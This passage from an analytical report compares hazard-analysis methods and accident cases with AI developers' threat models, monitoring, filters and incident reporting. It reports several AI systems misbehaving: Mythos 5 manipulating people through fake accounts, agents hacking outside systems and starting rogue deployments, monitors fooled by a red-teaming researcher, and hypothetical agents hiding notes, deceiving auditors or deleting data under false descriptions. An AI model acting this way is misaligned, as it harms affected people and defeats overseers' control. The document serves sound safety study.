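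A match doesn't prove much foresight, because almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Broader definitions of a match also produce more matches. When the researchers sorted incidents into 24 types, half had no matching disclosure before or after they happened. That share fell to 42 percent with seven broad categories, and to 26 percent when a warning about any AI harm counted.

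Tesla had the best record among the companies with the most disclosed incidents. It had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, largely because it warned investors about accidents involving driver assistance. Allmendinger and colleagues also found that only about 1 percent of all incidents led a company to revise its disclosure to mention the incident.

### Children and workplace agents

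Studies of particular groups and uses show where safety work is misdirected. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 reported incidents involving children by the failure most directly responsible. About 59 percent were failures in how organizations deployed or governed a system, or in how people relied on it. Another 22 percent were misuse, and only 15 percent were failures of the model itself. In one case, a school's weapon detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The detector's ordinary error became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

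Tests that examine only a model's answers would miss most of these failures. The exact percentages are less certain, because the two people who classified each incident agreed only moderately on the type of failure. They also had to choose one failure per incident, though many involved several.

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the risks of AI agents at work. They had a language model write 8,356 short scenarios for 2,078 real job tasks, then compared them with 222 recorded workplace incidents. One category, geopolitical and security risks, appeared only in the incidents, probably because the researchers had asked the model about one job task at a time.

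Only eight scenarios, about 0.1 percent, involved an agent manipulating people, as Claude Mythos 5 tried to do with its fake accounts in July 2026. One incident doesn't show that manipulation is common, and La Malfa and colleagues warn that their percentages describe the scenarios rather than real workplaces. But a company that used the percentages to set its testing priorities would have ranked manipulation near the bottom.

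Workers rated a sample of the scenarios as highly plausible, averaging 4.03 out of 5. This is reassuring about the scenarios' quality but is little evidence that the set is complete, because workers could rate only the scenarios they were given.

### Testing hazard analysis in hospitals

Hospital records provide a more direct test of FMEA, the method of working out how each part of a process can fail. Staff report many small incidents, including ones that harmed nobody, so the records depend less on dramatic accidents.

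Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams at English teaching hospitals that had listed possible failures in the use of two antibiotics. The researchers checked these lists against 22 incidents from the hospitals' records, all from the three years before the analysis. The teams had named the type of failure in 13 of them, or 59 percent. Seven of the nine misses were omitted doses, the most common problem in the records, so the teams missed a failure that was already occurring in their hospitals.

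The teams' scores were also poor guides to the reported incidents. How often they expected a failure had little relation to how often staff reported it, and they rated failures as more severe than the reported incidents were. The severity mismatch isn't strong evidence against the ratings, because teams are supposed to consider how bad a failure could get, and 22 mild incidents don't rule out a rare severe one.

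Shebl and colleagues also explain why multiplying the scores can mislead. A failure that scores 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for difficulty of detection has a total of 192, and one more point of severity adds 64. A failure that scores 8, 3 and 8 also totals 192, but one more point of severity adds only 24. An increase in severity therefore adds least to the totals of some of the most dangerous failures.

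Predictions at a cancer center in England had a similar success rate. Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, compared a list of 36 possible failures in lung radiotherapy with 38 incidents over two years. The list covered 25 of the incidents, or 66 percent. Most of the other 13 were delays or scheduling problems, which the team apparently had not seen as safety failures. One was a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

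In both cases, the predictions matched only the general kind of failure. The radiotherapy list, for example, had a single entry for a treatment plan that the machine can't deliver, though that failure could have many causes. Incident reports can fill some of the gaps in such lists. *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops* describes a reporting system linked to an existing analysis, which led staff to add 16 overlooked failures in about 15 months.

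Checking hazard lists against incident records is not new. Suokas (1988), in *Evaluation of the Quality of Safety and Risk Analysis*, observed that people often criticized safety analyses as incomplete, but hardly anyone had tested the methods scientifically. Suokas and Pyy ran such a test in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, using 51 incidents from seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. A similar test for robotaxis would answer many of outsiders' questions, but companies would have to share their hazard logs.

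### Which method finds more?

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. Each of three groups of seven students analyzed a train door, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. They had two hours per system to list the software's safety requirements.

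| Method | Share of requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |

STPA produced the most requirements but also took the longest. Students using it found about 36 percent more requirements than students using FMEA and spent 23 percent more time, so they found only about 10 percent more per minute.

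The first column's three shares add up to 100 percent, which suggests that the researchers divided each method's count by the total length of all three lists. If so, a method with a longer list scores higher, no matter how much the lists overlap. The score also can't account for hazards that every group missed, because the researchers compared each list with the students' own findings and not with real accidents. Students with little experience may not represent professionals, and Sulaman and colleagues found little difference between STPA and FMEA on a car's braking system.

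The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for US utilities, compared methods for analyzing hazards in the digital controls of nuclear plants. It concluded that no single method could deal with all the hazards, and suggested combining two existing methods. Sandia National Laboratories then developed a procedure that uses STPA to find unsafe commands and fault trees to work out their consequences. The two complement each other because STPA doesn't estimate likelihoods, and someone has to supply the events that a fault tree combines.

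### Predicted failures that have been rare

Hazard analysts can also predict failures that never happen. In the radiotherapy study, 25 incidents matched failures on a list of 36, so at least 11 of the listed failures produced no reported incident in two years. A safety analysis should include failures that are worth guarding against even if they never happen, and this one included treating the wrong patient.

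One famous prediction about self-driving cars is that a car unable to stop would have to choose whom to hit. In 2016, researchers at MIT put such dilemmas online in a game called the Moral Machine, which collected about 40 million decisions from around the world. The investigations of Uber, Tesla, Cruise and Waymo describe no such choice.

The dilemma requires a car that has recognized both people, can predict both collisions, and has time to steer but not to stop. Real cars have usually failed well before that point. Uber's software didn't recognize that a person was crossing, and Cruise's took about half a second to respond to a woman lying in front of the car. Better perception could make forced choices more realistic, though it would also give the car more time to brake. Software does make less dramatic trade-offs between people, such as how close to pass a cyclist, but crash reports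 rarely reveal these.

The second example is a malicious remote takeover. In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek disabled a Jeep's transmission over the internet while a reporter, who had agreed to the demonstration, was driving it on a highway near St. Louis. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Investigators don't appear to have traced any road crash to a criminal attack of this kind. One of the closest cases came in 2010, when a former employee of an Austin car dealership used its repossession system to remotely disable more than 100 customers' cars.

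These two predictions shouldn't count equally as false alarms. The forced choice was based on a poor understanding of how automated cars fail. The takeover was a demonstrated hazard, and the recall and later security rules may partly explain why no attacks were recorded. Attackers may also have lacked a motive, which could change quickly. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weaker evidence about future attacks than a lack of recorded brake failures would be about the reliability of brakes.

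A harm that is missing from an incident database may also still have occurred. Jiao and colleagues list several types of harm for which they found no case involving children, including objectification and noise pollution. But they recorded 316 cases of sexualization, many of which someone else might have classified as objectification. Journalists are also unlikely to report noise from a data center as a harm to a particular child.

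### Are some failures impossible to foresee?

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known argument that some accidents are inevitable. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he drew on the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to argue that small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one in systems where parts interact in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't easily see, and where events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in. Extra safety devices may not help, because each one adds new interactions.

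The Flash Crash fits Perrow's theory better than any of the car accidents do, because it involved fast interactions between different firms' programs. It even goes beyond the theory, since no program had to fail first. Knight Capital's loss was just as fast, but an ordinary FMEA could have listed the failure. Perrow himself thought that most accidents were more ordinary and that better management could prevent many of them.

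John Downer, also a sociologist, proposed a different explanation in 2011. He described "epistemic accidents," which happen when engineers rely on a belief that is false but reasonable given what anyone knows at the time. His main example is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost part of its roof in flight in 1988. Engineers had expected cracks in the metal skin to release the cabin's pressure in a controlled way, and the accident showed that they had misunderstood the cracks. Unlike Perrow's accidents, epistemic accidents don't need a complicated chain of events. They can also happen again in the same way until engineers correct the belief.

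Downer's theory should apply most to new technology, where engineers have had little chance to find their mistakes. The behavior of AI agents is a plausible case. Mythos 5 repeatedly carried out attacks it recognized as harmful, although it would have been reasonable to expect that such a model would not. The 737 MAX is a weaker case. Boeing wrongly believed that pilots would respond in about four seconds, but its own simulator test had already given it reason to doubt this.

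Researchers who study high-reliability organizations replied to Perrow that some groups run dangerous, complicated systems for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity networks. They found that the people running these systems trained constantly, used overlapping checks, paid close attention to small errors, and let junior staff make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even a low-ranking sailor who sees a hazard on deck can stop a landing.

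This reply also has a selection problem, because the researchers chose organizations that already had good records. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the US military's control of nuclear weapons, which had looked like another success, and found a long series of near misses. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, and two colleagues later objected that aircraft carriers and air traffic control are not good tests of Perrow's theory, because their operations are well understood and have some slack. For example, a pilot who can't land safely can usually go around and try again.

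The Berkeley account nevertheless explains many of the misses better than Perrow or Downer does. Uber had video of its operators looking away, Knight had 97 emails about an error, and Boeing's engineers had asked about the single sensor, but the information didn't reach someone who would act on it. Careful organizations are good at preventing this kind of failure. They have a harder time when the technology changes faster than they can learn from its small errors. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, kept relying on a judgment about internet access that it had made for weaker models.

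## What the cases imply for AI threat modeling

AI developers' threat models are much narrower than an aircraft maker's hazard analysis. Developers start from a few catastrophes and ask whether a model could help cause one. They mostly leave out smaller failures, such as a deleted database or a breached government website.

### How developers model threats in late 2026

A developer first chooses which catastrophes to consider and describes how a model could contribute to each. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the danger becomes realistic, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer strengthens its safeguards, for example by filtering answers or protecting the model from theft. Finally, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Because the chosen outcomes are catastrophic by definition, most of the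 work goes into judging what the model can do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for existing kinds and one for new kinds. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research, and a model can reach it by doubling the pace of AI progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the pace would bring 81-fold (9 × 9).

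Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The 186-page August 2026 report covers three threat models, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*: misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend; automated research; and chemical and biological weapons. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that the company raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low."

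Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but under the current policy a high risk no longer automatically triggers a pause. The chief executive and another Anthropic officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, and the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on comparisons with competitors.

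OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* strongly criticized the framework for dropping persuasion as a category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators, covers harmful manipulation, along with hacking, weapons and loss of control.

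Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and reserves them for threats that need the strictest measures. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

All three companies therefore leave most ordinary harm to other policies. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for hacking, although its agents hacked systems in the 2026 incidents. OpenAI's novelty test would probably exclude an agent that deletes a customer's data, since people do that too. A narrow focus can keep a team from neglecting the worst harms, but small failures can show how a large one could happen. If an agent can get around a restriction to finish a routine task, an agent attempting sabotage could get around it the same way.

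### Human supervisors with no measured failure rate

Uber relied on operators to watch the road but rarely checked whether they did. At an AI company, the person in the operator's role may be an engineer who approves an agent's code or a worker who answers alerts. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss how well safeguards work, but it doesn't specifically require the company to measure how often human reviewers miss problems.

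In a more direct test of automated supervision, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to act as a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same. That conclusion may not hold for a model that can plan without writing its plans down.

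A better entry in a threat model would give the reviewers' miss rate, measured by slipping harmful changes into their normal work. A reviewer who catches all 30 planted changes could still be missing almost one in ten harmful changes. To be reasonably confident that the miss rate is below 1 percent, a company needs about 300 planted changes without a miss.

### Controls that nobody has tested

Knight Capital's staff confirmed that the firm's controls existed but did not ask whether they covered its order router. Anthropic made a similar mistake with the filters that stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. Constantin reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the filters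 and the logging, so the usual reviews could not reveal the gap.

Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. This suggests little misuse, though the count depends on a model's judgment of which conversations were dangerous.

Anthropic does test the filters themselves. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) announced in October that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds ways around them at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look. But these tests don't show which traffic never passes through the filters. Anthropic's policy also requires the company to report important departures from the safeguards it has described, but this makes a gap public only after someone has found it.

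A threat model should state which routes each control covers, when someone last tested the control on each route, and what happened. For these filters, a weekly test could use every platform to send a harmless request that the filters should block, and alert staff if any request got through or left no record.

### No plan for what the system does next

A Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it because its designers had not given it a safe response to that situation. An AI agent can also make a mistake worse, for example by trying to repair a database it has damaged or by hiding what it did.

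OpenAI's governance framework has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting serious incidents. These mainly cover what the company does, rather than what the agent does in the minutes before anyone responds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, also pointed out that the company had not yet said how it would respond to capabilities at the highest threshold.

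News reports suggest that published safety frameworks have given too little attention to this stage. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) compared a list of safety measures that other researchers had compiled from 13 frameworks with the responses described in thousands of news articles about AI incidents. About 40 percent of the labels it assigned to those responses were for types missing from the list, including restricting a system or one of its features. Some of the missing types, such as lawsuits and denials, aren't safety measures a developer would plan, so the gap in safety planning is smaller than 40 percent.

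A better entry would specify what state an agent should stop in, who can stop it, and what happens to unfinished work. Stopping can itself cause harm, for example if the agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records.

### Many copies with the same fault

Waymo's remote staff could handle requests from individual cars but not from a large part of the fleet at once. AI agents are even more alike than these cars, because thousands of copies may run the same model with the same instructions. If another copy of that model checks their work, it may make the same mistakes.

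Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses part of this problem by separating "pervasive" misalignment from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. But the company's policy does not cover how many alerts its staff could handle if many agents went wrong at the same time. An entry should state how many copies are running, what they share, and when a fault in one is reason to stop the rest.

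### One entry written out

Suppose a company runs 200 copies of a coding agent. The agents write changes to the company's software, an engineer approves each change, and a release system with full access to customer data deploys it. All the numbers in this entry are invented.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Loss | Customers permanently lose records. |
| Hazard | An approved change contains a command that deletes live customer data. |
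| Predicted sequence | An agent has to move customer records to a new database, but the move keeps failing on 2,000 damaged records. The agent adds a step that deletes them and describes it as cleanup. A busy engineer approves the change, and the release system runs it. |
| Severity | Critical if the backups are also lost. Otherwise, customers lose access for up to four hours. |
| Likelihood | The agent added a harmful step in 6 of 500 simulated tasks with a similar obstacle. Real agents meet such an obstacle about once a day. |
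| Control: limited access | The release system keeps deleted records for 30 days, and agents cannot change this setting. A weekly test deletes dummy records through every release route and restores them. |
| Control: human review | Engineers missed 24 of 300 planted harmful changes (8 percent). No engineer reviews more than 40 changes a day. |
| Control: automated review | A model from another developer missed 15 of the same 300 changes (5 percent). Both reviews missed 6 (2 percent). |
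| After an alarm | The release system blocks the change and cuts off the agent's access. The agent does not attempt repairs. The engineer on duty can stop all agents without asking a manager, and staff practice this every three months. |
| Many copies | One confirmed case stops every copy working on similar tasks. A new model starts with five copies. |
| Review the entry when | The company changes the model, gives it a new tool, runs more than 200 copies or has a near miss. |

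At these rates, an agent would write a harmful change about every 12 weeks, and one would pass both reviews about every 11 years. If the company had assumed the two reviews failed independently, it would have expected that to happen only every 57 years. The 30-day recovery period is the most important control because it still works when both reviews fail.

If an agent deletes data through a sequence of events other than the specific one in the entry, the company will know that its analysis missed something.

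### STPA applied to an AI research agent

A structured method can help a team find such sequences. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that leading AI companies described workshops and expert discussions but no systematic way to identify hazards. Google DeepMind's framework update later that month did mention "systematic risk identification."

Mylius analyzed a hypothetical AI company whose research agent might be untrustworthy. The agent could read and change the company's code and browse the web. A weaker but trusted model and a second copy of the agent checked its work, and a human auditor examined suspicious results. Software erased the agent's memory between tasks. This setup came from an earlier paper that sketched a safety case for such an agent.

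The analysis listed six losses and gave examples from a list of 18 hazards, then concentrated on the agent sending secret code outside the company. Mylius asked how each command in the system could be unsafe, and worked out four scenarios in detail:

- The security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because managers want the research finished.
- A bug stops the memory from being fully erased, and nothing checks that it was.
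- The agent persuades the auditor that malicious code is trustworthy.
- The agent hides notes in ordinary files, so it can continue a plan after its memory has been erased.

The scenario with hidden notes partly anticipated the public messages that passed between separate runs in the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test. In both cases, information carried over between tasks that were supposed to be kept separate.

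The study shows that STPA can produce useful scenarios for AI agents, including organizational ones that a test of the model alone would miss. It doesn't show that STPA finds more than other methods, because no other team analyzed the same system. Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find similar causes. The company was also hypothetical, and the analysis covered only the period after the agent was deployed.

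Cost is a common objection to STPA. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in one of the company's services. Fixing these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers' time was a modest expense for a large company, but the pilot concerned the reliability of a service, not the behavior of an agent that might work against its owner.

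### Do accident lessons apply to catastrophic AI risk?

The main objection to using these cases is that a car doesn't try to deceive its testers. Uber's software would have made the same mistake in front of an inspector. A capable, misaligned agent might behave well during tests, wait until its reviewer was tired, and choose the kind of harmful change that both reviews usually miss. That would invalidate the 11-year estimate for the coding agent, which assumes that harmful changes are like the planted ones.

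Analysts also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. Carmakers and airlines improve safety after accidents, but nobody can rely on doing the same after a catastrophe that leaves few people able to make the improvements.

Even a hostile agent needs an opportunity, and organizations often provide one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviewed disasters such as the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* and argued that people usually knew of the hazards but did not act on them, because of rushed work, poor communication or pressure to save money. Such problems are just as common at technology companies. Anthropic, for example, partly blamed a failure of operational security for its models' 2026 attacks on outside systems.

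Kroll and colleagues go too far in rejecting questions about risk "from AI", especially from hypothetical future systems. A company with excellent communication and careful managers could still train a model that deceives them, since nobody yet knows how to rule that out. Organizational lessons apply well to access, monitoring, shutdown and reporting, but they are of little help in judging how likely a model is to have harmful aims or whether it is hiding them.

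Computer security is a better guide to that part of the problem than accident investigation, because security engineers already assume an intelligent opponent. METR's researcher took this approach by trying to defeat Anthropic's monitors. Anthropic's policy also recommends that once AI can automate research, developers consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence that they are safe.

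### Incident reports and near misses

Threat models can improve only if someone compares them with what later happens. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list the four kinds of incident the law covers:

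- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behavior don't count.

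New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline, according to The Paypers.

Replit's deleted database, the Medicare breach and the UK test all appear to fall outside this definition. None is known to have injured anyone, and in the UK test the model deceived a stranger, not its developer. Only the deception category covers an event before anyone is harmed, and it applies only if the developer judges that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

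Near misses are more common than disasters, so they give more chances to check predictions. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for doing this in AI. A useful system would cover cases where an agent exceeded its access or a control failed, even if nobody was hurt. Companies may fear that such reports would be used against them in court, so regulators might have to limit their use in lawsuits, as US law already does for safety board reports.

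### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see failures that never become public. From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments," in which agents run without permission.

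CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that by November 2026, Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access." The terms of such access affect what reviewers can see and publish. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR had much more data for a November review of the section on automated research. Anthropic could remove nonpublic information from that review, but METR could disclose the removals.

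METR used that access to review the company's assessment and partly disagreed with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have struggled to check this.

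Preparing for an outside review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found its fourth unauthorized-access incident after staff gathering material for METR noticed transcripts missing from its first search, which had covered about 141,000.

Evaluators still depend on the company for access, and they can miss whatever it failed to record, such as the contractor conversations that bypassed the filters. They could better test how well threat models predict failures by keeping dated copies of each one. After an incident or near miss, they could then publish which entry had predicted it, how likely the company had thought it was, and whether the listed control had worked.
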